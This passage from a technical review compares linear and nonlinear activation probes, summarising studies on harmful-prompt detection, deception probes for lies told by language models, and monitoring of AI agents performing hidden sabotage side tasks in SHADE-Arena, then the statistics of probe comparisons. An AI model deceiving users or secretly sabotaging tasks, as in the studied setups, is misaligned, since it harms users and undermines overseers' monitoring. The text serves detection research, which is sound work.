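A polynomial probe adds powers and products of the activation's coordinates to the linear score. Oldfield and colleagues used terms up to the fifth degree:

score = w₀ + w·z + Σ λₖᵣ · (uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ, summed over k from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64

Here z is the averaged activation, and w₀ + w·z is an ordinary linear probe. Each higher degree k has 64 learned directions uₖᵣ. The probe measures how far the activation lies along each direction, raises the result to the power k and multiplies it by a learned weight λₖᵣ.

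The squared terms are enough to decode both of the nonlinear codes from the earlier examples. If harm is stored as a magnitude, squaring the projection onto the harm axis gives the squared distance from zero. For two features a and b, each 0 or 1, the probe can compute 2(a + b) − (a + b)², which equals their XOR.

Oldfield and colleagues trained the probe one degree at a time, by fitting a logistic regression, freezing it, adding the squared terms, freezing those, and so on. The polynomial probe therefore starts from the linear probe's decisions and learns only corrections to them. This makes it less likely to do worse than the linear probe, as some MLPs did in earlier comparisons. For Gemma-3-27B, the linear probe has 5,377 parameters, while the polynomial probe and the largest MLP each have about 1.38 million.

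### Validation scores and test scores

Oldfield and colleagues set aside a random 20% of the training prompts as validation data and used them to choose settings and layers. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 on the validation prompts and on the separate test set. "Shortfall closed" is the MLP's gain divided by the linear probe's distance from 100, which equals one minus the error ratio.

| Language model | Validation, linear → MLP | Shortfall closed | Test, linear → MLP | Shortfall closed | Test, polynomial |
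|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 97.83 → 98.31 | 22% | 88.03 → 88.49 | 4% | 88.86 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.37 → 98.21 | 32% | 86.70 → 87.86 | 9% | 88.05 |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.77 → 97.57 | 43% | 85.53 → 85.48 | 0% | 85.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.10 → 97.12 | 41% | 83.24 → 83.77 | 3% | 84.48 |

The linear probes scored about 86 out of 100 on the test set and 96.5 on the validation data. Yet the MLP's average gain over them was 0.5 points on the test set, compared with 1.3 on the validation data. A lower linear score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an MLP can fix more errors.

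On Gemma, the MLP gained about half a point on both the validation and test sets. Suppose that on 1,000 validation prompts the linear probe makes 22 errors and the MLP makes 17. Now suppose that on 1,000 test prompts both probes get another 100 wrong, because those prompts are unlike the training prompts or their labels follow a different standard. The error counts become 122 and 117. The MLP still makes five fewer errors, but the share of the linear probe's errors that it avoids falls from 23% to 4%.

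This can't explain the Qwen result, where the gain itself disappeared. The MLP on Qwen probably learned patterns that hold in the training collection but not in the test set. A random validation split can't reveal this, because its prompts come from the same collection and may include close variants of training prompts.

Tuning on the validation data also favoured the MLP, because it had 27 combinations of settings to try and the linear probe had six. But the validation set has about 17,000 prompts, so picking a combination that did well by chance should add a few tenths of a point at most, far less than the MLP's 1.8-point gain on Qwen.

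Wrong test labels might also lower the maximum score, although Oldfield and colleagues don't estimate how many there are. Wrong labels can't explain all the errors, because the four models share one test set and the polynomial probe on Gemma scored 88.86, so at least that score is possible with these labels. Llama's linear probe scored 5.6 points lower, and the MLP improved on it by only 0.5 points. Much of the remaining difference may be due to information that Llama, a far smaller model, lacks at that layer.

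The validation gains were largest on Qwen and Llama, but they also shrank the most on the test set. The gains on Gemma and gpt-oss carried over fully or almost fully. Qwen and Llama are both base models, without chat training, but four models are too few to tell whether that explains the difference.

### The choice of layer

In Llama-3.2-3B, the choice of layer mattered as much as the choice of probe. The polynomial probe gained 1.30 points on the test set at layer 16 (83.18 to 84.48) but only 0.16 at layer 12 (84.62 to 84.78). A linear probe at layer 12 did slightly better than a polynomial probe at layer 16. The main comparison covered only layers 16 and 20 for this model, so it showed a larger nonlinear advantage than there was at the best layer.

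In Gemma, the MLP's test gain was also larger where the linear probe was weaker, at 1.34 points at layer 40 compared with 0.46 at layer 32. A nonlinear advantage at one layer may therefore mean only that a linear probe can read the same information at another layer. This explanation fits the validation gain less well, since the polynomial probe still led by 1.73 points at Llama's layer 12.

Two probes can also differ more on particular kinds of prompt than their overall scores suggest. At Gemma's layer 40, the polynomial probe was almost 10 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on two categories, private information about individuals and social stereotypes. Chance may have inflated these differences, because they were among the largest across many categories and each category contained only some of the 1,700 prompts.

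### Hard datasets and shifted datasets

A dataset is hard for a probe if the probe still makes errors after training on plenty of data of the same kind. These errors reflect what the probe can extract from the activations. A dataset is shifted if its items differ from the training items in content, wording or labelling standard, in which case errors also depend on which patterns happened to predict the label in the training data.

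Researchers can tell the two apart by training a new probe of the same type on part of the new dataset and testing it on the rest. If the new probe does much better, the old probe's errors came mainly from the shift.

The WildGuardMix test set seems to be at least partly shifted from the training data. The linear probes scored 10 to 12 points lower on it than on the validation prompts, which they had not trained on either. Some of that difference could come from the share of harmful prompts in each set, since F1 depends on it.

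Oldfield and colleagues also took probes trained on WildGuardMix, using Gemma's layer 40, and tested them on three other datasets. On ToxicChat, where about 7% of 5,083 prompts are toxic, F1 was 46.3 for the linear probe, 53.0 for an MLP and 57.7 for the polynomial probe. The MLP caught more toxic prompts than the linear probe (82.8% against 78.7%) and wrongly flagged fewer harmless ones (10.1% against 12.5%), so its higher F1 is not only due to a different cut-off.

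On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the MLP's F1 was 1.1 points higher than the linear probe's, but the MLP flagged more of both the harmful and the harmless texts, as a linear probe with a lower cut-off would. The third dataset, 200 harmful prompts from HarmBench, was too easy to be useful for comparing the probes. The linear probe missed two prompts, the MLP missed one, and the polynomial probe missed none.

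Oldfield and colleagues attribute many of the false alarms to different labelling standards. For example, the MLP and the polynomial probe both flagged a request for bikini wallpapers that ToxicChat labels harmless, which Oldfield and colleagues consider reasonable under the standard the probes had learned. Some of the apparent headroom therefore comes from disagreements about what counts as harmful, which a more flexible probe can't resolve without examples of the new standard.

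### Lies of a different kind

Both kinds of probe can fail when the test data differ from the training data, even where a linear probe could succeed. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on a mixture that included 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, and tested them on four other kinds of lie told by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. Their polynomial probe used only linear and squared terms.

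The table gives AUROCs at two layers, one a fifth of the way through the model and the other two thirds. The last two columns are for logistic regression on different activations, which the researchers recorded after asking "Was your last response deceptive?" and filling in the answer "No".

| Kind of lie | Logistic | Polynomial | Follow-up, trained on other lies | Follow-up, trained on this kind |
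|---|---|---|---|---|
| False self-description | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.66, 0.67 | 0.54, 0.55 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Hiding knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40, 0.56 | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.43, 0.29 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.64, 0.31 | 0.52, 0.38 | 0.47, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.82 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.16, 0.12 | 0.42, 0.12 | 0.94, 0.95 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.93 |

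The polynomial probe did worse than logistic regression on average, and both were slightly worse than guessing. The probes trained on other kinds of lies had learned the wrong direction. The last two columns use the same type of linear probe on the same activations, but the average rises from 0.41 to 0.93 when the training data contain the right kind of lie. So for most of the table, the model has a usable signal for these lies, and a linear probe can read it.

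A probe's failure on a new dataset is therefore not evidence about whether the representation is linear. The perfect scores are also not evidence of a general lie direction, because a probe trained on one half of a dataset and tested on the other can use cues specific to that dataset.

Headroom can be misleading on shifted data. On the data for denying hazardous knowledge, the linear probe has an AUROC of 0.13, which leaves an apparent headroom of 0.87. Reversing the sign of the probe's weights would raise its AUROC to 0.87 without any nonlinearity.

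On a second model, Gemma-2-27B, the polynomial probe averaged 0.54 and logistic regression averaged 0.49. Much of this lead came from denied knowledge, where the polynomial probe scored about 0.5, which is roughly chance, and logistic regression scored about 0.33, which is worse than chance.

### Larger probes on familiar and unfamiliar lies

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, used the same collection of lies to study how the size of an MLP probe affects its accuracy. They trained the probes on cases where a system prompt had told a language model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about simple facts, and tested them on new examples of the same kind of lie and on three kinds that weren't in the training data. The experiment covered four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters.

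Making the probe 25 times larger, from 1,186 to 30,000 parameters, raised the AUROC by an average of 0.023 on familiar lies and 0.030 on unfamiliar ones. Even the smallest probe was an MLP with three hidden layers, so this result compares nonlinear probes of different sizes, not linear probes with nonlinear ones. When the smallest probe read activations, each hidden layer had only three units, and some of these tiny probes trained very unreliably.

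When probes were trained on 3,000 examples using one layer of activations, average AUROC rose from 0.961 to 0.976 as the hidden layers grew from three units to five, but reached only about 0.981 with 59 units. Much of the benefit of wider hidden layers may therefore come from relieving a bottleneck.

Goyal and colleagues also fitted logistic regression to the same inputs. The table compares its AUROC on familiar lies with that of the best of five MLP sizes. Each range covers the four language models.

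| Probe input | Logistic | MLP | MLP's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the question and reply only | 0.789–0.917 | 0.798–0.925 | 0.008 to 0.032 |
| Text, word probabilities and one layer of activations | 0.971–0.997 | 0.964–0.996 | −0.007 to −0.001 |
| The same with six layers of activations | 0.992–1.000 | 0.989–0.998 | −0.006 to −0.002 |

The MLP led on every language model only when the probes were given no information from inside the model. That lead reflects patterns in the text, so it is not evidence about how language models represent lies. When the probes were given activations, logistic regression scored so close to the maximum that an MLP had little room to do better.

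Scores on unfamiliar lies were well below the ceiling, but the results show signs of a distribution shift. With all the activations and the most training data, the average AUROC was 0.99 on familiar lies and 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. Increasing the training set from 300 to 3,000 examples lowered the unfamiliar score from 0.701 to 0.668, while the familiar score kept rising. More training data would not normally lower scores on a dataset that was only difficult.

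Their counts may also partly explain the reversed scores on denied knowledge. In the Mistral data, all 697 lies deny knowing the answer, but 588 of the 1,661 honest replies do not deny it. A probe that rated every denial as more honest than every other reply, and ranked replies at random within each group, would have an AUROC of 0.32. Wording alone could therefore push the score well below chance, though not as low as 0.13.

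### Sabotage by AI agents

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report a larger MLP advantage on shifted data. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that contradicts what the model should know. Most of the transcripts were ordinary conversations with an added question such as "Did you answer accurately?"

The researchers tested the probes on SHADE-Arena, an evaluation in which AI agents use tools to do office and coding tasks. In some runs, the agent was also instructed to carry out a hidden side task. After each step, the researchers added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared each probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes".

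The linear ensemble uses one linear probe at each of six layers and averages the results. The MLP ensemble does the same with MLPs of 256 hidden units. Both ensembles read the same token at the same layers, so the difference between them comes from the type of classifier. On Kimi K3, the linear ensemble had an AUROC of 0.89 and the MLP ensemble 0.94, which means the MLPs removed almost half of the ranking errors.

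Two more complex probes reached 0.98 on Kimi K3. One uses how activations vary together across tokens, and the other is a small transformer. Both use many tokens and combine the layers, so their further gain may come from using more of the transcript rather than from a better decision boundary. On the other larger models, all four types of probe scored within 0.05 of one another.

The result on Kimi K3 is good evidence that a nonlinear probe can be the better monitor. It is weaker evidence of a nonlinear encoding, because the probes were trained on conversations rather than sabotage, and the MLP may have learned a rule that transfers better. A linear probe trained on agent transcripts might match it, as the linear probes trained on each kind of lie did in the study by Moustafa and colleagues.

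Differences in training data may partly explain why the two studies found different results for nonlinear probes. The polynomial probe that did worse than logistic regression on Mistral was trained on far fewer and less varied examples than the MLPs that outperformed linear probes on Kimi K3.

### Medical questions

In the medical study, the main comparison uses the same kind of data for training and testing, and the linear probe scores far below the maximum. For *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) took 500 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. They paired each question with a correct and an incorrect answer and had Claude rewrite every pair in textbook, patient, clinical note and colloquial styles. They trained probes on 400 questions in the textbook style and tested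 them on the other 100 in all four styles.

Across four language models, logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.775 on the textbook style and about 0.68 on the other three styles. An MLP with 128 hidden units scored 0.037 higher on average and made roughly an eighth fewer ranking errors.

Mishra and colleagues say this gain isn't meaningful and call the signal "dominantly linear", mainly because the two probes' confidence intervals overlapped in 15 of 16 combinations of model and style. But they warn that overlapping intervals don't show that two conditions are equal, and the intervals were wide, with 200 test items per combination. The average gain exceeds PoolBench's threshold of 0.03, so the signal would count as nonlinear by that standard.

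The MLP clearly beat logistic regression only on clinical notes in Llama-3-8B, where it scored 0.059 higher. A simpler linear probe, based on the difference between the class averages, also beat logistic regression there, by 0.046, so most of the MLP's lead doesn't require a curved boundary. Logistic regression may have fitted the textbook style of the training data too closely to do as well on the clinical notes, which are full of abbreviations and sentence fragments.

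The study also shows how difficult it can be to tell a hard dataset from a shifted one. The MedQA probes averaged only 0.56 on MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance exam questions. The same probes scored 0.727 on MedMCQA items that Claude had rewritten, and new probes trained and tested on the rewritten items reached 0.766. Most of the improvement from 0.56 to 0.766 therefore came from the rewriting rather than the retraining, so it is little evidence that the shift caused the low score.

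When Claude rewrote only the questions and left the answers unchanged, the MedQA probes stayed at 0.56, so the difficulty seems to come from the original answers. They may be hard to judge, or they may differ in form from the answers the probes were trained on. Training and testing a probe on the original MedMCQA items would help separate these explanations.

### Headroom and gaps compared

The table lists the main comparisons, with all scores out of 100. Oldfield and colleagues report F1 scores, and the other studies report AUROCs. The nonlinear probe is an MLP except in the study by Moustafa and colleagues, who used a polynomial probe. Headroom is calculated as if the labels were perfect.

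| Task | Test data compared with training data | Linear score | Headroom at most | Nonlinear gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, validation (Oldfield and colleagues) | same | 95.1–97.8 | 2.2–4.9 | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Harmful prompts, test set (Oldfield and colleagues) | partly shifted | 83.2–88.0 | 12.0–16.8 | −0.1 to 1.2 |
| ToxicChat (Oldfield and colleagues) | shifted | 46.3 | 53.7 | 6.7 |
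| Medical answers (Mishra and colleagues) | same source, four styles | about 68–78 | about 22–32 | 3.7 on average |
| Familiar lies, six layers (Goyal and colleagues) | same | 99.2–100 | 0–0.8 | −0.6 to −0.2 |
| Unfamiliar lies, Mistral (Moustafa and colleagues) | shifted | 47 | 53 | −5 |
| Unfamiliar lies, Gemma (Moustafa and colleagues) | shifted | 49 | 51 | 5 |
| Agent sabotage, Kimi K3 (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | shifted | 89 | 11 | 5 |

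The gap between the probes does not grow steadily with headroom. On shifted data, the nonlinear probe scores anywhere from 5 points below the linear probe to almost 7 points above it, even though most of these comparisons left a lot of headroom. A low linear score makes a large gain possible, but it may also mean that both probes learned the wrong thing.

The comparisons on matching data are the best evidence about what the activations contain. For harmful prompts, the MLP made up between a fifth and two fifths of the shortfall on validation data, so those activations probably hold information about the labels that a linear probe misses. Little of the gain carried over to the test set for Qwen and Llama, so some of that information seems specific to the collection. For medical answers, the gain was smaller and less certain.

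In the mean-shift study by Lee and colleagues, by contrast, the MLP gained almost nothing on paired hallucination data, although it had some room to improve. Nonlinear probes therefore seem to extract extra information for some concepts and datasets but not others, so a tie on hallucinations is no reason to expect a tie on harmful prompts.

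## How many test examples a comparison needs

Many gaps between linear and nonlinear probes are a percentage point or smaller. With a few hundred test examples, chance can easily produce a gap of that size or hide one. A tie below the ceiling is therefore weak evidence that the probes perform equally well, unless the test set was large enough to detect a difference that matters.

### Comparing the probes item by item

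Suppose a linear probe and an MLP classify the same 200 test items, with these results:

| | MLP right | MLP wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Linear right | 152 | 8 |
| Linear wrong | 16 | 24 |

The linear probe's accuracy is 80% and the MLP's is 84%. This gap comes entirely from the 24 discordant items, which one probe gets right and the other gets wrong. On the other 176 items, both probes are right or both are wrong.

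McNemar's test, the standard test for comparing two classifiers on the same items, uses only the discordant items, those that exactly one classifier gets right. If the probes were equally accurate, each discordant item would be equally likely to favour either one. With 24 discordant items, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 8 would then occur about 15% of the time, so a 16 to 8 split could well be due to chance.

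A test that treated the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of items would be less sensitive. Items that are hard for one probe tend to be hard for the other, so the two scores rise and fall together when the sample of items changes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula, in which A and B are the two classifiers' scores on an item:

variance of the difference = (Var(A) + Var(B) − 2·Cov(A, B)) / number of items

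In the example, pairing cuts the standard error of the gap from 3.8 to 2.4 percentage points because of the covariance term.

Mishra and colleagues compared scores on medical questions by checking whether two confidence intervals overlap, which loses the benefit of pairing. Two 95% intervals of equal width separate only when the gap between the scores exceeds 3.9 times the standard error of one score. A paired test needs a gap of only 1.6 standard errors if the two scores have a correlation of two thirds. The MLP's average lead in their study might therefore look different in a paired analysis.

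### Fewer than six errors

When all n discordant items favour the same probe, the exact two-sided McNemar test gives:

p = 2 × (1/2)ⁿ

If all the discordant items are in the same direction, five give p = 0.063 and six give p = 0.031, so the test needs at least six to reach significance at the usual 5% level. If the linear probe makes only five errors, the test cannot show at that level that an MLP is better, even if the MLP makes none.

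Some published comparisons involve only a few errors. On the simple facts that Aiersilan used with Llama, the linear probe had an accuracy of 0.933 on 80 items, or about five errors. Wang, Wei and colleagues compared three detectors of harmful prompts that each made about two errors, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.5.

The exact test is stricter than necessary. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated error rates for 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact test's false positive rate averaged only 2%, although the test nominally allows 5%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value. Its false positive rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios, and it had more power to detect a real difference.

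If one probe is right on seven discordant items and the other on one, the exact test gives p = 0.070 and the mid-p test gives p = 0.039. Five discordant items are enough for significance at the 0.05 level on the mid-p test if they all favor the same probe. Because the linear probe makes five errors, the MLP can be significantly better on this test only if it corrects all five and makes no new ones.

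### The number of items for a given gap

To plan a comparison, researchers need to choose the gap they want to detect and estimate how often the probes will disagree. Connor published a formula for this in 1987, which *mcnemar 2 sided* implements in a few lines of R code:

N = [z₁·√ψ + z₂·√(ψ − δ²)]² / δ²

Here N is the number of test items, δ is the true gap in accuracy, and ψ is the share of discordant items. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84.

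An MLP that raises accuracy from 99.0% to 99.2% and one that raises it from 80% to 84% both make 20% fewer errors than the linear probe. If each MLP corrects two of the linear probe's errors for every new one it makes, the first comparison needs about 11,800 test items and the second about 590.

The comparison depends on the number of discordant items, and both test sets would contain about 70. These items are 20 times rarer at 99% accuracy, so researchers need 20 times as many test items to get the same number. Without pairing, the comparisons would need about 35,000 items at 99% accuracy and 1,450 at the lower accuracy.

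The result also depends on how often the MLP makes new errors:

| Discordant items | 99.0% against 99.2% | 80% against 84% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the gap (no new errors) | 3,900 | 190 |
| Three times the gap | 11,800 | 590 |
| Five times the gap | 19,600 | 980 |

With 80 items, the chance of detecting even the larger gap would be below one in five if the share of items that only one probe classified correctly were three times the gap. WildGuardMix's 1,700 test items would be enough to detect an accuracy gap of about 1.4 points.

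Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for new evaluations, based on an example with a gap of three percentage points. This is too few when accuracy is near the ceiling. If the linear probe is 99% accurate, the MLP must correct nearly four fifths of its errors, without making any new ones, for a 1,000-item test to have 80% power to detect the difference.

### Simulated power and exaggerated gaps

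In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimate power by simulation. They assume an accuracy gap and an agreement rate, generate many artificial test sets with these properties, and count how often McNemar's test detects the gap in the right direction.

Researchers can base these assumptions on validation data. For models submitted to SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering benchmark, accuracy gaps and agreement rates on validation data each correlated at 0.99 with those on test data. Before deciding how large a test set to build, probe researchers could count the validation items that only one of the two probes classifies correctly, if both sets come from the same source.

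Card and colleagues applied their method to language benchmarks, using the best accuracy reached on each by May 2020. The last column below shows the smallest gain detectable with 80% power, divided by the error rate remaining at that accuracy.

| Test set | Items | Best accuracy | Smallest detectable gain | Share of remaining errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI (pronouns) | 147 | 94.5% | 5.26 points | 96% |
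| MRPC (paraphrases) | 1,725 | 92.0% | 1.62 points | 20% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 1,821 | 97.2% | 1.02 points | 36% |
| QNLI (questions and answers) | 5,463 | 97.5% | 0.55 points | 22% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 390,965 | 91.0% | 0.11 points | 1% |

MRPC and SST-2 are about the same size. A comparison on SST-2 can detect a smaller gain in points, but that gain is a larger share of the errors because scores are closer to the ceiling. The papers that claimed a record on SST-2 reported an average improvement of only 0.57 points.

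Small test sets also exaggerate the differences they do detect. With 1,000 items in the earlier comparison of 99.0% with 99.2%, the probes would disagree on about six items, and the exact test requires a lead of at least six. Any significant result would therefore show a gap of at least 0.6 points, three times the true one or more. A set of small studies could contain many ties and a few large nonlinear gains, even if the true gain were small and the same in every comparison.

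### "Collapsed" comparisons

In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) used simulations to estimate the statistical power of probe comparisons. In one experiment, they compared logistic regression with an MLP of 20 hidden units on activations from BERT, an earlier language model. They trained each probe with five random seeds at each dataset size.

One task was to predict which of six length categories a sentence belonged to. The MLP was 2.5 to 4.9 percentage points more accurate, depending on the dataset size, but power was too low until the test set reached 3,072 items.

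The other task was to detect whether two neighbouring words had changed places. The average gap was 2.2 points with 64 test items and 1.3 points with 16,384, and even the largest test set did not have enough power. Zhu and colleagues say such a comparison "collapses", meaning the two set-ups are effectively identical, so collecting more data would be pointless.

That conclusion seems too strong. If the MLP had a steady lead of 1.3 points, 16,384 items would give less than 80% power only if the probes disagreed on more than a third of them. More likely, the lead was not steady. The reported gap is an average of absolute differences, so the MLP may have scored higher with some seeds and lower with others. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that training sometimes ended in poor solutions. The comparison may therefore have failed because training was unstable, not because the two probes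 extract the same information.

### Showing that two probes are equivalent

A non-significant result can mean that there is no meaningful difference or that the data are too few or too variable to detect one (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026, *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*). It therefore does not show that two probes perform equally well.

Equivalence testing distinguishes these cases. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider negligible. They then run two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the MLP is better by at least the margin and one of the hypothesis that it is worse by at least the margin. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the probes are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the gap to lie entirely inside the margin.

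Suppose both probes are 80% accurate on 500 items, and each is right on 30 items that the other gets wrong. The accuracy gap is zero, with a 90% interval of about −2.5 to +2.5 points. This shows equivalence within 4 points but not within half a point.

A study can also find a statistically significant difference that is inside the equivalence margin, or it can find neither a difference nor equivalence. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, calls the second result undetermined. Many published ties between probes on small test sets are probably undetermined.

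Lakens also gives a sample-size formula, which for paired items and a true gap of zero becomes:

N = (1.645 + 1.282)² · ψ / Δ² ≈ 8.56 · ψ / Δ²

Here Δ is the margin and the power is again 80%. The table uses the same shares of discordant items as before, 0.6% at 99% accuracy and 12% at 80% accuracy.

| Margin | Linear accuracy 99% | Linear accuracy 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Half a percentage point | 2,100 items | 41,000 items |
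| 20% of the linear probe's errors | 12,800 items | 640 items |

If the equivalence margin is a fixed number of accuracy points, equivalence is easiest to show on easy datasets, where it means the least. At 99% accuracy, a margin of half a point is half of the linear probe's errors, so an MLP that made 40% fewer errors would count as equivalent. At 80% accuracy, the same margin is only one error in 40. Setting the margin as a share of the errors removes this advantage of easy datasets. Drug regulators use a similar relative standard, counting two versions of a drug as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio between them lies between 0.80 and 1.25.

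Choosing a 20% margin is still a judgment, and researchers should make it before seeing the results. Lakens suggests that, where theory gives no guidance, they could use the smallest effect their sample can reliably detect. This would be a poor default for probes. With 80 items and a linear accuracy of 99%, the margin would be about 2.5 points, but an MLP could gain at most 1 point.

A large dataset can show that two probes are equivalent within a narrow margin. On HaluEval-Dialogue, which has 20,000 items, Lee and colleagues found the MLP 0.001 AUROC below logistic regression for each of three language models. Hanley and McNeil's 1982 formula gives a standard error of about 0.0014 for each AUROC, if half the items are hallucinated. Even without pairing the two probes' scores by item, the 90% interval for the gap would run from about −0.004 to +0.002. That interval fits within a margin of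 20% of the linear probe's ranking errors, which is at least 0.007, so these trained probes were equivalent by that standard, although Lee and colleagues did not run an equivalence test.

### PoolBench's plan

Unusually, Agarwal fixed a power plan for PoolBench before running the main experiments. The smallest difference the benchmark is meant to detect is 0.05 AUROC. Each of the five cross-validation folds has about 140 test passages per class, and the plan gives a 95% interval of ±0.0276 for the AUROC on one fold.

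That figure is optimistic for many of the concepts. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives it for an AUROC of about 0.95. At 0.89, in the middle group where the nonlinear flags occurred, the interval would be about ±0.039, and at 0.70 it would be about ±0.061.

Combining the folds gives about 700 passages per class, which narrows the interval around a score of 0.89 to about ±0.018. The estimated gap between two probes is often more precise than either score, because both probes are tested on the same passages. The sample of passages alone is therefore unlikely to explain gaps well above the 0.03 threshold.

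The linearity check passes a concept if its estimated gap is below 0.03, however uncertain the estimate is. It can't reliably distinguish a true gap of 0.027, which should pass, from one of 0.031, which should fail. An equivalence test would require the gap's whole confidence interval to be below 0.03.

### Templates, pairs and the effective number of items

The sample-size formulas assume that the test items are independent. Items are usually not independent if they come from the same template, state the same fact in different ways, or give correct and incorrect answers to the same question. For example, a probe that misclassifies a fact in one wording will probably misclassify it in another.

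The usual correction, which *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* applies to equivalence studies too, divides the number of items by the design effect:

effective number of items = N / [1 + (m − 1)·ρ]

Here m is the number of items in each group and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. If a dataset has 2,000 statements, with each of 500 facts written in four forms, and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 2.5 and the effective number of items is 800. If the four forms of each fact always gave the same result, the effective number would be 500.

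The effect can be large. For DROP, a set of 9,622 reading questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one, so the questions were about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. For RACE-H, another reading test, the correct standard error was only 10% larger than the naive one.

In a comparison of probes, ρ is the correlation between the differences in the two probes' results on statements about the same fact, not between the results themselves. It can be negative, for example if the MLP has a lower cut-off than the linear probe for calling a statement true. The MLP will then gain on the true version of some facts and lose on the false version, and these changes partly cancel within each pair. Researchers should therefore estimate the effect of this correlation from their own data, either with Miller's clustered formula for paired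 differences or by resampling whole facts instead of single statements.

The 20,000 items in HaluEval-Dialogue are presumably paired answers. Even if each pair provided only as much information as a single item, the interval for the MLP's gap would widen to about −0.006 to +0.004, which is still inside the 20% margin.

### Random seeds

Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so repeated training on the same data gives almost the same probe. An MLP starts from random weights and can learn a different decision boundary in each run. A larger test set does not reduce this variation, because a poor training run can lower the score on many items at once.

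Aiersilan averaged each probe's score over three seeds and reports standard deviations of up to 0.025 AUROC. A standard deviation of 0.025 would give the average a standard error of about 0.014, which is more than the largest gap between his two probes (0.010). The sampling of test items adds further uncertainty, with a standard error of about 0.034 for 80 items and an AUROC of 0.91.

Running a probe with five seeds on 80 items produces 400 decisions, but the extra seeds don't add test items. Researchers can average each probe's result on each item over the seeds, compare the two probes' averages item by item, and report the variation between seeds separately. Reporting only the best MLP run would favour the MLP. If the runs differed only by random variation with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of five would be about 0.012 above the average.

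### Choosing the best layer

Selecting a layer by its test score inflates the result in a similar way. If ten layers had the same true AUROC of 0.91 and their errors on an 80-item test set were independent, the best score would be about 0.05 too high on average. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers have similar activations and are scored on the same test items, but it is still larger for the probe whose scores vary more between layers.

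*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* compares probes at the best layer for each model, language and token position. In Mistral, the best layer at the end of the prompt was 14 when the probe was trained on English and 2 when it was trained on Hindi. This large difference may partly reflect noise in the layer selection.

Agarwal chose one layer per language model, using the linear probe's average AUROC across all concepts on the training data. This avoids picking a layer for each concept that scored well by chance, but it favours the linear probe, as does the choice of layer by Lee and colleagues. Researchers could instead choose layers on validation data or report the paired gap at every layer.

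Testing many layers, datasets and models also makes false positives more likely. Twelve independent tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, includes Holm's correction. With 12 tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/12, the next below 0.05/11, and so on. The correction makes real differences harder to detect, so a study with many tests needs more test examples.

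### Intervals for an AUROC near 1

An AUROC near the ceiling can look more precise than it is. *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)* reports simulations with a sample of 40 and a true AUROC of 0.9, in which three common 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 90% of the time. A Wilson interval contained it close to 95% of the time at that AUROC.

The usual methods for computing a confidence interval fail when the measured AUROC is exactly 1. *What a Near-Perfect AUROC Does Not Show* discusses a blood test for sepsis that ranked all 700 pairs of patients and controls correctly. Resampling the 53 people always gives an AUROC of 1, so the interval has no width. Treating the 700 pairs as independent gives an interval of 0.995 to 1, which is also misleading because each person appears in many pairs.

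The paper instead uses only 25 pairs, so that no one appears in more than one. If the true AUROC were A, the chance of ranking all 25 correctly would be A²⁵. This chance is below 5% when A is below 0.887, so 0.887 is a conservative lower bound. For a perfect AUROC on 80 items, with 40 in each class, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 0.93.

The failure is worse for comparisons between probes. If a linear probe and an MLP both score 1, every resample gives a gap of zero. An equivalence test based on those resamples would succeed with any margin, even if the test set had only ten items.

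## Whether the nonlinear probe could have found a nonlinear code

A large test set allows a precise comparison of two trained probes, but it doesn't show whether the MLP learned everything it could have. An MLP with too few training examples or poor settings can tie with a linear probe even if the activations contain a nonlinear code. The opposite error is also possible, because an MLP with enough data and capacity can learn a rule that the language model itself never computed.

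### Why an MLP can miss a signal

A quadratic probe on 4,096 coordinates has to search about 8.4 million squares and pairwise products (4,096 × 4,097 / 2). Suppose only one of these products is related to the label. The others will still correlate with the label by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n for n training examples. If the coordinates are independent, the strongest chance correlation will be about 5.3/√n, or 0.31 for 300 examples. If the related product has a true correlation of 0.2, it would rank behind thousands of irrelevant ones. It would take about 700 examples to bring the strongest chance correlation down to 0.2.

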